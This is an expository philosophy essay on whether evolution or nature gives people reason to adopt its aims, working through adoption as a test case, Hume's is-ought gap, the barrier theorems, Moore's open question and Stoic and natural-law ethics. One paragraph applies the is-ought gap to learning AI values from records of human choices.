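# Whether nature or evolution sets a standard for human values

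## The question and the terms it needs

People care for their children, resent cheats and feel loyal to their friends partly because of what they inherited from their ancestors, both biologically and through customs that each generation copied from others. Some thinkers conclude that people therefore have reason to side with the process that made them, with whatever that process tends towards, or with whatever it produces next. Others reply that neither the source of a value nor the direction of the process behind it settles whether the value is worth having. The dispute involves both moral philosophy and evolutionary biology, and it depends on several terms that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech.

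One case introduces most of the terms this question needs. Biologists explain parents' love for their children by descent. Ancestors who loved and looked after their young left more descendants than those who did not, and the descendants inherited the disposition. Suppose a couple adopts a child unrelated to either of them and has no biological children. They love the child and raise it well, and they will leave no genetic descendants. Have they gone against anything they have reason to follow?

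### The biological terms

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in some heritable trait and the difference affects how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common. An organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success, so two birds with the same build and habits have the same fitness even if lightning kills one before it breeds. Bloomfield (2022), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober on the point that organisms with equal abilities but unequal luck have unequal outcomes.

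Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on its relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is roughly the probability that two individuals share a given gene through common descent. The weight is 1/2 for a parent and child, 1/4 for an aunt and niece, and 1/8 for first cousins. So a woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children (2 × 1/4) adds as much to her inclusive fitness as she would by raising one extra child of her own (1/2). Kin selection theory builds on this arithmetic. As Gibson (2009) states it, altruism between individuals should vary with the probability that they share genes.

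By this measure the couple do badly. Their child's weight is zero, and the result would be the same if they were infertile, because, as Discover's *The Adoption Paradox* points out, adoption would still take resources that could have gone to close relatives. In many traditional societies people adopt a relative's child, which kin selection can explain, so the child in the example is unrelated. The couple's behaviour is not unusual. Another article in Discover lists contraception, vows of celibacy and careers that postpone childbearing among the everyday behaviour that no fitness-maximising brain would produce. *The Adoption Paradox* also mentions adoption in otters, llamas and sea lions, and reports a study of Alaskan brown bears that found cubs from other mothers in three of 104 litters, a rate close to that among North American humans.

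An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. Because the definition depends on past effects, parental love can be an adaptation even when it lowers the fitness of a particular couple today. Calling such a case a misfire, as people often do, assumes that the disposition had a target, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Adoptive love may not be the same disposition as love for a biological child. In a debate with Steven Rose on the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that love for biological and for non-biological children are different kinds of love. He cited Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's studies of abuse, but those compared biological children with step-children. A step-parent usually acquires the child along with a partner, whereas adoptive couples set out to adopt. The adoption example holds either way, as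 long as the couple love the child.

People also inherit beliefs, norms and practices by copying others. Cultural evolution is change in these through copying, variation and selection among people and groups. It can work against genetic fitness, because a norm favouring small families can spread between neighbours faster than the people who hold it reproduce. It also gives the couple descendants of a sort, because their child may pick up their manners, religion and opinion of adoption, and pass these on.

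### Values, reasons and moral truth

In one sense, a person's values are the things she cares about and treats as worth wanting, protecting or doing. That she values them is a psychological fact, and psychologists can look for its causes. But people also ask what is of value, or worth caring about, and a survey of what they do care about does not answer that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* makes the same distinction between two senses of "morality". The empirical sense covers the judgments, sentiments and codes that scientists try to explain, while the normative sense covers the norms people ought to adopt, whatever those turn out to be.

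"Reason" is ambiguous in a similar way. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes it from a motivating reason, which is the one a person acts on, and from reasons that merely explain. In its example, a finance minister introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If she is corrupt and acts because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the company's profits motivate her but don't count in favour of the tax. The reproductive success of the couple's ancestors helps explain why they can love a child at all, though they probably weren't thinking about it when they filled in the forms. That explanation doesn't settle whether their ancestors' success also counts for or against anything the couple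 did.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a normative reason. On a desire-based account, the couple have reason to raise their own fitness only if doing so would achieve something they want. On a value-based account, they have such a reason only if fitness, or something it brings about, is good. Others hold that a fact's counting in favour of an action is basic and cannot be analysed further. Someone who thinks that evolution gives the couple a reason has to fit that reason into one of these accounts or supply another. Other reasons could also outweigh it, so the couple might have some reason to bear children and still be right to adopt.

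Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, "it is good to give this child a home" could be true even if everybody denied it. The philosopher Richard Boyd, in a passage that Bloomfield quotes, models the view on scientific realism, which holds that scientific theories describe a reality largely independent of our theorising. Anti-realists deny moral realism. Some think moral claims express attitudes and so are neither true nor false, some think they are all false, and others think they can be true but that their truth depends on what people think or want.

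Ethical naturalism is the view that moral properties are natural properties, open in principle to empirical study. Despite what the name suggests to many readers, the view does not imply that what is natural is good. A naturalist who identifies goodness with well-being will judge the adoption by how the child and the parents fare, and need not consider their fitness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution, even philosophers sympathetic to ethical naturalism have typically been wary of drawing moral conclusions from evolutionary history.

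### The argument

With these terms, the case for a natural standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. **Origin claim:** a natural process produced our values.
2. **Direction claim:** that process has a target, meaning something it aims at, selects for or tends towards.
3. **Authority claim:** if such a process made our values, we have reason to adopt its target or to side with its outputs.
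4. **Conclusion:** we have reason to adopt the target of the process that made our values, or to side with its outputs.

The argument applies to the couple as follows. Natural selection produced the human capacity to love children, and selection has a target, say inclusive fitness. If a process with that target produced the couple's love, they have reason to pursue that target themselves. So they had reason to have children of their own or, failing that, to spend their time and money on nieces and nephews. They went against that reason by adopting a stranger's child.

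The origin claim is the least disputed of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it uncontroversial that the general capacity for moral judgment, and sentiments such as sympathy and guilt, have evolutionary explanations of some sort. Which sort is much disputed, and PhilPapers' *Evolution of Morality* lists kin selection, reciprocity, competition between cultural groups, sexual selection, costly signalling and accident among the candidates. The capacity for moral judgment may be an adaptation or a by-product of general intelligence.

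Some realists go further and say that people hold certain moral beliefs because they have grasped that those beliefs are true, much as they do in mathematics. It is hard to see, for example, how selection could have instilled some people's conviction that everyone should stop having children. These realists deny that selection dictated the content of every value, but they can still accept that the minds people use to reflect on values evolved, which is enough for the argument to begin.

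Some people use the origin claim to support particular norms, and others use it to argue that ethics is an illusion. Sober (1998), in *Evolution and ethics*, observes that nobody can consistently do both.

The dispute is over whether evolution has a direction and whether it has any authority over human values. Darwinian theory, as biologists now understand it, denies that evolution is directed towards an end, yet people who know the theory still speak of what selection is "for". Two essays from online discussion forums show how much informed readers can disagree. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* suggests that humanity is doing astonishingly well by natural selection's goals, even with contraception. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that it is technically incorrect shorthand to say that evolution optimised humans for inclusive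 fitness.

Inclusive fitness is only one possible target, and a defender of natural standards who picks another may find no fault with the couple. The philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought that human goodness depends on what human life is like, denied that choosing not to have children is defective just because being unable to reproduce is a defect.

The authority claim is a bridge premise, meaning that it links a fact about where values came from to a claim about what people have reason to do. Without such a premise, the argument has to cross the is-ought gap, the thesis that no purely factual premises entail a conclusion about what ought to be. *Evolution to Autonomy* notes that none of the standard approaches to evolutionary ethics has won general agreement on how to cross it. Critics ask why a trait's past success at spreading genes should count for anything when people deliberate today.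 Defenders' answers differ according to what they want people to side with.

### Process, target and outputs

Siding with the process might mean wanting natural selection to continue, or accepting whatever result it produces. The couple do not seem to oppose it in either sense. Selection continues whether or not they reproduce, and it includes couples who leave no offspring as much as those who leave many. If their disposition to adopt is heritable and leaves them with fewer descendants, selection will make it rarer, as it normally does with such traits. A person could oppose the process in a stronger sense, for example by trying to prevent differences in reproduction from affecting which traits the next generation has, but adopting a child does not do that.

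Siding with the target is more demanding. It means treating whatever the process selects for as a goal, and if that is inclusive fitness, the couple have fallen short of it.

The outputs are the things the process has produced, such as parental love. A couple who adopt an unrelated child out of that love act on an output of selection at the expense of its supposed target. The same adoption can therefore be neutral towards the process, contrary to the target and faithful to an output, so an argument that switches between these terms can seem to support a conclusion it does not establish. An appeal to outputs may not need the direction claim, since a process with no target still has products. But it must specify which outputs count, because selection produced both parental tenderness and the tendency of male lions to kill unrelated cubs when they take over a pride.

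Outputs also include whoever or whatever comes after us, such as later generations, later cultures, and perhaps later kinds of being whose values have little in common with ours. Suppose the couple's neighbours have large families, these families grow for three centuries, and the people then living regard love for an unrelated child as a foolish waste. Those people are also outputs of the process. Does the prospect of such people give the couple any reason now to see the adoption that way? Anyone who says yes gives authority to successors just because they come later, which does not follow from giving authority to fitness or to the feelings people already have.

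### Authority and evidence

Respect for what nature has kept can also take a much weaker form. On the evidence reading, what nature or tradition has kept is evidence about how to achieve ends we already have. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg develop the idea for proposals to improve the human body and mind. Complex evolved systems are hard to understand, and, as Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, observe, interventions in them often fail or backfire. Someone who proposes an improvement should therefore be able to explain why evolution has not already made it. *Evolution heuristic*, a short summary of the idea, gives three kinds of acceptable answer:

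- The environment has changed, so that a trade-off which once paid no longer does. A body that stores fat readily is an asset in a famine and a liability beside a full refrigerator.
- Evolution selects for inclusive fitness, while we judge the change by some other standard, such as the welfare of the people affected. Bostrom and Sandberg call this value discordance.
- Technology can make changes that natural selection could not reach with the means at its disposal.

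Value discordance separates the two readings most clearly. On this idea, the gap between fitness and welfare is an ordinary reason to set evolution's result aside. Someone who gave fitness authority over our values could not accept that reason so readily. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the later version of the chapter, addresses the feeling that improving on nature is hubris. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that one root of this feeling may be "fundamentally prudential rather than ethical". People may sense that meddling is risky and mistake this for a sense that it is wrong.

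The two readings often recommend the same thing, but they differ when nature's way turns out not to serve the goal. Suppose the couple learn that infants in nearly every known society sleep beside an adult. They might take this as a sign that closeness is good for babies and move the cot into their bedroom. Then suppose careful trials show that the child would sleep better, and no less safely, in its own room. If the couple relied on the custom as evidence, it no longer supports keeping the cot in their bedroom, and they can move it back. If they thought the custom had authority, they still have a reason to keep the child beside them, and others can fairly ask what it is.

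## From facts to values: what logic allows

Parents who keep a cot beside their bed because people everywhere have done so are inferring what they ought to do from a fact about custom. David Hume complained about such inferences in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), at the end of the first section of Book III. He says that writers on morality start by arguing that God exists or making observations about human life, using "is" and "is not", and then switch without notice to sentences that all contain an "ought". Hume wants them to explain the change, because "this ought, or ought not, expresses some new relation or affirmation", and he can't see how anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations.

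### Two readings of Hume's complaint

Many philosophers take the passage to mean that, as a matter of logic, an argument that ends in an "ought" needs a premise that already contains one. This is the is-ought gap, which logicians usually call Hume's Law.

Others read the passage as a point about motivation. It closes a chapter in which Hume argues against the rationalists, who thought reason alone could tell right from wrong. Oliver Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, reads it in this context. For Hume, passions set the ends of action and reason finds the means. Reason works by relating ideas to one another, and Hume lists seven relations, including resemblance, identity and causation. None of them leads from "is" to "ought", and the rationalists have not identified an eighth. Hume also thinks that moral judgments move people to act and that reason alone does not,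 so the rationalists have left out a desire or sentiment.

Hume's word "deduction" doesn't settle which reading is right, since eighteenth-century writers used it for many kinds of reasoning. Both the logical gap and the motivational gap could be real, but closing the first requires a further premise, while closing the second requires somebody who cares. Most of the modern debate concerns the logical gap.

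### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior argued that the logical thesis is false, using nothing beyond elementary logic. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, boils Prior's case down to two arguments. The short one has a single premise:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

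This is valid, because "P or Q" follows from P whatever Q is. The long one uses that either-or sentence as a premise:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is valid too, so Prior has a counterexample whether or not the either-or sentence is a moral one. If it is, the short argument goes from a fact to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the long argument goes from only non-moral premises to a plainly moral conclusion.

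Prior's dilemma does not provide a way to discover duties. A person who accepts the either-or sentence only because tea is common in England will drop it on learning that tea is not common, and so cannot use it to derive a duty. Still, the dilemma shows that the usual statement of the gap between facts and values is too loose, and philosophers have tried to make it more precise.

One option is to deny that every sentence must be either moral or non-moral. Campbell Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior needs this assumption, because without it he has set up a false dilemma.

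Pigden proposed a different repair in 1989. He treats the gap as one case of a general fact about logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises. In the short argument, you can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument stays valid, so the moral words occur there vacuously. In the long argument, you can't make that replacement in the premise and keep the conclusion, so the moral words there are not vacuous. Pigden proved that if a non-logical expression appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it appears there vacuously. The proof applies to "ought" as it does to any other non-logical word, so you also can't derive non-vacuous conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

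The proof makes an exception for logical words such as "not" and "or". Deontic logic also treats "it ought to be that" and "it is permissible that" as logical words, and in its standard versions "necessarily p" entails "p is permissible", so Pigden has to say that deontic logic isn't really logic. Gerhard Schurz accepted in 1997 that it is, and proved that whatever is inside the scope of "ought" in such conclusions can be replaced without making the argument invalid. The short argument would still be valid if it ended with the claim that New Zealanders ought to be pampered. But Schurz's proof needs an agreed list of normative words, and the two sides are often arguing about whether a given word is normative.

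### What the barrier theorems prove

Prior-style tricks also work against principles that hardly anyone doubts. "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were. This raises the same dilemma for the principle that particular facts don't entail universal claims. In *Barriers to Consequence*, Restall and Russell (2010) used this similarity to treat several such principles together, including the one that facts about the past don't entail claims about the future.

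Their method uses models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. A model for "ought" consists mainly of a set of possible worlds, with one world marked as actual and a subset marked as ideal. "It ought to be that p" is true in the model if p holds at every ideal world, and "p is permissible" is true if p holds at one or more of them. If we change only which worlds count as ideal and leave the facts at every world as they are, "Tea-drinking is common in England" always keeps its truth value, but "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" can change from true to false.

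In 2010 Restall and Russell called a sentence normative only if, in every model where it is true, some change to the model makes it false. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”* (2010), Peter Vranas showed that this definition is too narrow. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is true in any model where Jane is not a citizen, and no change of ideals will make it false there. So it doesn't count as normative, and neither does "Every citizen ought to vote", for the same reason. These sentences aren't descriptive either, so their theorem doesn't cover them. Vranas also found that the theorem fails in a language with a word for necessity, because there "necessarily p" entails "it ought to be that p".

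Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, answered both objections with a weaker test and an explicit exception. A sentence is now normative if there is at least one model where it is true and a shift of ideals that makes it false. "Every citizen ought to vote" passes. Premises are descriptive if no shift of ideals can make them false once they are all true. The theorem is then:

Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion stays true under every shift of ideals in every model where the premises are true.

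To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then there is a model where the premises are true and a shift of ideals that leaves the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they remain true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

Prior's short argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whatever the ideals are. The premises of his long argument, taken together, are not descriptive, because changing the ideals can make the either-or sentence false when tea-drinking is uncommon. The exception also covers a less artificial case that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "nobody can save the drowning man" entails "it is not the case that somebody ought to save him". This conclusion about duty follows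 from a fact, and it follows under every possible set of ideals.

Russell's definitions imply that the exception holds whenever descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion. So she has proved that facts entail an "ought" only where the choice of ideals makes no difference, which means no one can learn which ideals to have by deducing an "ought" from facts.

The models assume that any set of ideals can go with any set of facts. A philosopher who thinks some facts carry values within them will reject that assumption, at least as a picture of reality. Pigden would reply that the theorem is only about logical entailment. Even if a world with certain natural facts must also contain certain moral facts, a sentence linking the two would be a necessary truth but not a truth of logic. He also warns that the is-ought gap doesn't support the view that moral claims lack truth values. Claims about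 the future don't follow from claims about the past, but nobody thinks they are neither true nor false for that reason. Russell's 2023 book, *Barriers to entailment*, puts the is-ought gap alongside less disputed barriers such as this one, and Pigden reports that it proves versions of all of them in a single logic.

### Promises and goals

John Searle thought he could cross the gap by a more interesting route. In a paper of 1964 he offered this derivation:

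1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle adds factual conditions to get from the utterance to the promise, for example that Jones spoke English and wasn't acting in a play. He gets from the promise to the obligation by definition, since promising means undertaking an obligation. The last two steps hold only if nothing has cancelled or outweighed the debt. Smith might, for example, have let Jones off. Searle calls the promise an institutional fact, one that exists only because people have rules under which certain words count as promising.

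R. M. Hare replied, also in 1964, that the value judgment comes from accepting the rules. A historian can report that, under the code of honour, a gentleman who refused a proper challenge to a duel failed in an obligation, without thinking that anybody ought to have fought. To conclude that the gentleman really ought to have fought, the historian would have to accept the code. Similarly, an observer can report that Jones owes five dollars by the rules of promising, but concluding in earnest that Jones ought to pay depends on accepting that people should keep to those rules. That is a normative premise, though it is so familiar that it is easy to overlook.

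Searle's defenders can say that anyone who seriously calls something a promise has already accepted the rule. If so, "Jones promised" is not a purely descriptive premise, and the gap between facts and values remains. If "Jones promised" only reports what the rules are, Hare's objection still applies. Either way, the derivation would do little to support a natural standard, because any obligation Jones has comes from something he did within a practice that people maintain, and people have made no such commitment to natural selection.

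Facts do support another kind of "ought", one that is relative to a goal. In Curry's example, a traveller who wants to reach Grand Central Station ought to catch the Number 4 train, provided that it stops there. This means roughly that the train serves the traveller's goal, which a timetable can confirm or refute. A poisoner whose victim recovers may be correct, in the same sense, to say that he ought to have used a larger dose, even though he had no normative reason to use any.

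A biologist can correctly say that, relative to the goal of inclusive fitness, a couple with nieces and nephews ought not to adopt a stranger's child. This gives the couple a reason not to adopt only if they have that goal or it is worth having. Reading nature as evidence requires only goal-relative claims, because it treats what nature has preserved as information about how to achieve goals.

### Moore's open question

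G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) concerns what goodness is and has little to do with inference, though it is often confused with Hume's. Suppose someone claims that "good" means "favoured by evolution". Then asking "Is what evolution favours good?" would be asking whether what evolution favours is favoured by evolution, and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. Yet people who understand the words do wonder whether what evolution favours is good. The question is open, so the definition must be wrong. Moore thought that every such definition would fail in this way, whether it appealed to nature or to something supernatural, so defining "good" as "commanded by God" would be the same mistake.

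A person can therefore accept either Hume's argument or Moore's without the other. Someone who identifies goodness with well-being rejects Moore's conclusion but can agree with Hume that no "ought" follows by logic alone from a list of facts.

The usual reply to Moore compares goodness to water. In 1700, someone who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was H2O, if anyone had suggested it. Yet water was H2O, as chemists later found by investigation. An open question therefore shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, not that they refer to different things. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property, even though that isn't what the word "good" means.

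The reply leaves ethical naturalism possible, but it doesn't establish that goodness is identical to any particular natural property. Chemists had grounds for identifying water with H2O because its composition explains how it freezes and boils, and what gases come off when a current passes through it. Someone who identifies goodness with fitness needs similar grounds, and the identity would have to fit most of what people recognise as good, with some allowance for error. It fits badly, because it implies that a male lion that kills another male's cubs does something good, and that a couple who give a stranger's child a home do something bad. Well-being is a far more plausible candidate than fitness.

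Even if a naturalist discovered that goodness is identical to some natural property, facts about that property would not logically entail conclusions about goodness unless the argument included that identity as a premise. Similarly, "there is H2O in the glass" doesn't logically entail "there is water in the glass" without the premise that water is H2O.

### Eight errors under one name

Moore coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" for a mistake he thought he had found, and later writers have applied it to almost any suspicious appeal to nature. Curry found at least eight alleged errors that go by this name. The examples below all concern revenge, which Curry thinks evolutionary theory can explain.

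| Alleged error | Example |
|---|---|
| Moving from "is" to "ought" | People hit back when attacked, so they ought to. |
| Moving from facts to values | Hitting back deterred attackers, so it is valuable. |
| Identifying good with the things that are good | Deterrence is good, so deterrence is what goodness is. |
| Claiming that good is a natural property | Goodness is whatever keeps a group at peace. |
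| Going in the direction of evolution | Evolution is making people less vengeful, so we should help it along. |
| Assuming that what is natural is good | Revenge is natural, so it is good. |
| Assuming that what exists ought to exist | There have always been feuds, so there should be. |
| Substituting explanation for justification | He hit back because his ancestors survived by doing so, so he was right. |

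An argument that moves from "is" to "ought" leaves out a premise, which the speaker may be able to supply. Claiming that good is a natural property is an error only if ethical naturalism is false, and critics have to argue that it is. The appeals to evolution's direction, to naturalness and to what already exists each rely on a substantive moral principle. Curry accepts the objections to all three appeals. He says that orthodox evolutionary theory gives evolution no direction, and that to a naturalist every possible state of the universe is equally natural, so naturalness can't pick out the good ones. Moore made some of these points against Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics.

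Curry defends a Humean view on which moral values are products of evolved passions for cooperation. He argues that none of the eight versions of the naturalistic fallacy objection refutes this view, including the demand that moral values be justified. Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Curry thinks it is equally pointless to ask whether our basic moral values are justified. He compares them to a sweet tooth. Evolution explains why people find sugar sweet, and he sees no further question of whether sugar is *really* sweet.

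The comparison is limited, because people criticise some of their values in the light of others, as when a man who longs for revenge is ashamed of it, and nothing similar happens with sugar. Curry himself judges whether an evolved passion is moral by asking whether it promotes the common good. Someone who proposed fitness as the test would want to know why the common good is a better one, which the evolutionary history of the passions doesn't explain.

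### Where the bridge premise enters

According to Martyna Derszniak-Noirjean (2020), in *References to nature*, no one would deny that nature has some relevance to how people should act, but writers rarely explain what that "some" amounts to. Writing an argument out in full forces the explanation. Take the claim that the disposition to take revenge is adaptive, so we ought to keep it:

1. Revenge is adaptive. *A(r)*
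2. Therefore, we ought to keep the disposition to take revenge. *O K(r)*

Here *A(x)* means that x is adaptive, *K(x)* that we keep x, and *O* that it ought to be so. A model with two worlds shows that the argument is invalid. At one world people keep the disposition, and at the other they lose it. If only the first world is ideal, the conclusion is true. Now let only the second be ideal, and the conclusion is false, while revenge is as adaptive as it was before. The missing piece is a general claim:

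3. For every trait, if it is adaptive, we ought to keep it. *∀x (A(x) → O K(x))*

Adding this claim, the bridge premise, makes the argument valid. The premise has the same form as "Every citizen ought to vote", so Russell's theorem applies to it, and facts entail it only in trivial cases. For instance, "No trait is adaptive" entails it, but also entails that we ought to get rid of every adaptive trait.

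The biologist E. O. Wilson left out a premise like this when he argued that, because our genes come from a common pool and return to it, we ought to do nothing that imperils the pool. Peter Singer supplied the missing premise, that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes. Curry agrees with Singer that Wilson neither stated nor defended it. But Singer concluded from this that no science could ever find ethical premises in our biological nature, and Curry rightly objects that this doesn't follow. Showing that one argument lacks a premise doesn't establish where values in general come from.

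A good argument can need a bridge premise. "The stove is hot, so don't touch it" relies on the premise that people ought to avoid burning themselves, which goes unstated because nobody disputes it. Once a defender of a natural standard states the bridge premise, the objection about "is" and "ought" no longer applies, and the dispute is over whether the premise is true. The premise that we ought to keep adaptive traits is easy to attack, because it would require us to keep a knack for cheating undetected if that were adaptive. A defender could make the weaker claim that being adaptive gives us *some* reason to keep a trait, which other reasons may outweigh. That claim is harder to refute by example, but it needs its own argument.

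Other premises could link facts to values. One is that we ought to keep whatever helps people live together in peace. If fear of revenge does this, it follows that we ought to keep that fear. The argument is valid, but it no longer uses the trait's effect on fitness, except perhaps as evidence of its effect on peace. Philippa Foot's theory of natural goodness would supply another premise, that facts about a species' way of life determine what counts as a defect in its members.

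### The same gap on the human side

The gap between facts and values applies to facts about human beings as well as facts about evolution. It is a fact that evolution may favour fitness, but it is also a fact, which a psychologist could establish with a survey, that human beings care about kindness and knowledge. If *C(x)*, meaning that humans care about keeping x, replaces *A(x)* in the formal argument, the same two worlds show that the new argument is invalid. A new bridge premise, that we ought to keep whatever humans care about keeping, would make it valid. That premise is open to challenge too, since people have cared a great deal about family honour and racial purity. Anyone who cites Hume against fitness and then treats what people happen to value as the standard has to explain why.

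Hume's point about motivation partly separates kindness from evolution's supposed target. A person who cares about kindness already has an end to act on, but evolution's target gives her one only if she cares about it too. This explains why appeals to fitness don't move most people, but it doesn't show that they shouldn't. It also provides no argument against a man who longs to have as many descendants as possible. On a desire-based account of reasons, the difference in motivation is also a difference in reasons, but that account is itself a bridge premise, and those who hold a value-based account reject it.

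People who deliberate about kindness, though, usually begin from the thought that cruelty is bad or that a child needs help, not from the premise that they care about kindness. These thoughts are already normative, so no value has to be derived from a fact. A defender of fitness may likewise begin from the premise that reproductive success is good. Both can then argue validly, and the choice between them depends on which premise is more credible after reflection. Human values may well be far more credible, but that has to be shown on their merits.

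The same difficulty comes up when engineers try to teach values to AI systems from records of human choices. Austin Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that such records can't determine what a system ought to value. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the system's later behaviour, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri considers the objection that designers could assume people have a utility function (a single numerical ranking of outcomes) and use the data only to estimate it. He replies that this assumption is itself a normative commitment, so the gap remains. His argument conflates two problems. Whether a choice came from a whim or a commitment is a question of fact, which interviews or repeated trials could help to answer. But no number of records would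 settle whether people, or machines, ought to have that commitment. Designers need a bridge premise to settle that, such as that a system ought to do what its users would endorse on reflection, and they have to defend it as a moral claim.

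## Living according to nature: whether the natural order is good or has a purpose

One bridge premise, that people ought to live according to nature, has had defenders for more than two thousand years. Its ablest defenders thought that the natural order was good in itself, or that someone good had arranged it. On their view, a person who looks to nature for guidance starts from a value, not just from neutral facts.

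### The Stoics

Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoics held that the goal of life is to live in agreement with nature, and that this is the same as living virtuously. Diogenes Laertius, who compiled the opinions of the Greek philosophers some five centuries later, gives a reason for this in *Vitae philosophorum*: "our individual natures are parts of the nature of the whole universe." Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

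1. The universe is a single rational being, and its order is as good as it could be.
2. Each person's nature is part of the nature of that being.
3. A part does well by playing its role in a good whole.
4. So each person does well by playing the role that the order of the universe gives them.

The later Stoic Epictetus quotes Chrysippus, the third head of the school, as saying that he would choose health as long as he did not know what was coming, but would want to be ill if he knew that he was fated to be. He says that a foot with a mind would likewise be willing to get muddy when the walker had to cross a muddy road.

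Hume's objection does not apply here, because the argument's first and third premises already contain values. The weak point is the first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics*, the Stoics took the order of the cosmos to be coextensive with the will of Zeus. They also offered proofs that the world is alive and rational. Diogenes records one of these proofs in *Vitae philosophorum*: an animal is better than a non-animal, and nothing is better than the world, so the world is an animal. Alexinus, a contemporary of Zeno, parodied this style of proof by arguing that being a poet is better than not being one, and nothing is better than the world, so the world is a poet.

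Without the first premise, the second gives little reason to think that people live well by playing their part in the universe. People are certainly parts of it, but cells can be parts of a tumour, and few would say that they do well by playing their part there.

The Stoics also disagreed about which nature to follow. According to a passage of Diogenes in *Wisdom from the Early Stoics, Zeno of Citium 57* (2023), Cleanthes, the second head of the school, meant only the nature of the universe, while Chrysippus meant human nature as well. Chrysippus's version is closer to the natural law tradition and easier to apply, since people know more about human beings than about the plan of the cosmos.

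### Natural law without an inference from facts

Thomas Aquinas gave that tradition its classic form in the thirteenth century. He argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that God's reason governs the universe by an eternal law, and that natural law is rational creatures' share in that law. The first precept of natural law is that people should do and pursue good, and avoid evil. Aquinas works out what this involves by looking at what human beings are naturally inclined to do. Like everything else, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society.

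This theory does not require people to maximise their descendants. Aquinas was a friar, and he had to explain why celibacy is not a sin. He answered that the duty to have children falls on the human community as a whole, so an individual may leave it to others. On this account, a couple who adopt a stranger's child and have none of their own would not break natural law, and they would pursue one of the goods on Aquinas's list by raising the child.

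John Finnis denies that Aquinas infers what people should do from facts about their inclinations, although Aquinas seems to do so. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis says that the first principles of natural law do not follow from facts about human nature, or from anything else. He thinks people grasp directly that seven things are worth pursuing: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. For example, a child who keeps asking questions comes to see that knowledge is better than ignorance, without inferring this from the fact that humans are curious.

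Finnis also argues that denying the value of knowledge is self-defeating. A sceptic who seriously asserts that knowledge isn't worth having presumably thinks that this truth, at least, is worth knowing. But this doesn't show that knowledge is valuable for its own sake, because the sceptic may value the truth only as a means to winning the debate or sparing others some wasted effort.

If Finnis is right, natural law does not derive an "ought" from an "is", since it begins with claims about what is good. Other Thomists, including Henry Veatch, have objected that this gives nature too small a role. Finnis can answer that the goods depend on human nature, since different creatures would have different goods, even though nobody learns what the goods are by studying human nature. This position is coherent, but it makes the goods authoritative because people can see that they are worth pursuing.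 The fact that a natural process produced the inclination towards them adds nothing to that authority. Someone can therefore accept every good on Finnis's list and still reject the claim that nature has authority over human values.

### Mill's dilemma

John Stuart Mill thought that appealing to nature rested on a confusion. In his essay *Nature*, published in 1874, the year after he died, he distinguished two principal meanings of the word. It can mean everything that happens or could happen, together with the causes, and in that sense a steam engine is as natural as a strawberry. It can also mean only what happens without deliberate human action.

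If nature is everything that happens, people follow it whatever they do. A man who eats his dinner and a man who swallows poison both act in accordance with the laws of nature, so telling them to obey those laws is pointless. It would be more useful to tell them to study the laws. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet obeys the laws of nature even if he falls, but he should attend to the laws of balance to cross safely. Mill suspects that many people who recommend following nature dimly have this sensible advice in mind. It is advice about means, and fits the evidence reading.

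The Stoics had an answer to this part of the dilemma. They compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart. The dog has to go where the cart goes, but it can walk willingly or be dragged. Similarly, a person can fail to follow nature by resenting it, even if she can't avoid obeying its laws. This makes the Stoic advice meaningful, but the advice is about attitude and doesn't help someone decide what to do. It also depends on the natural order leading somewhere good.

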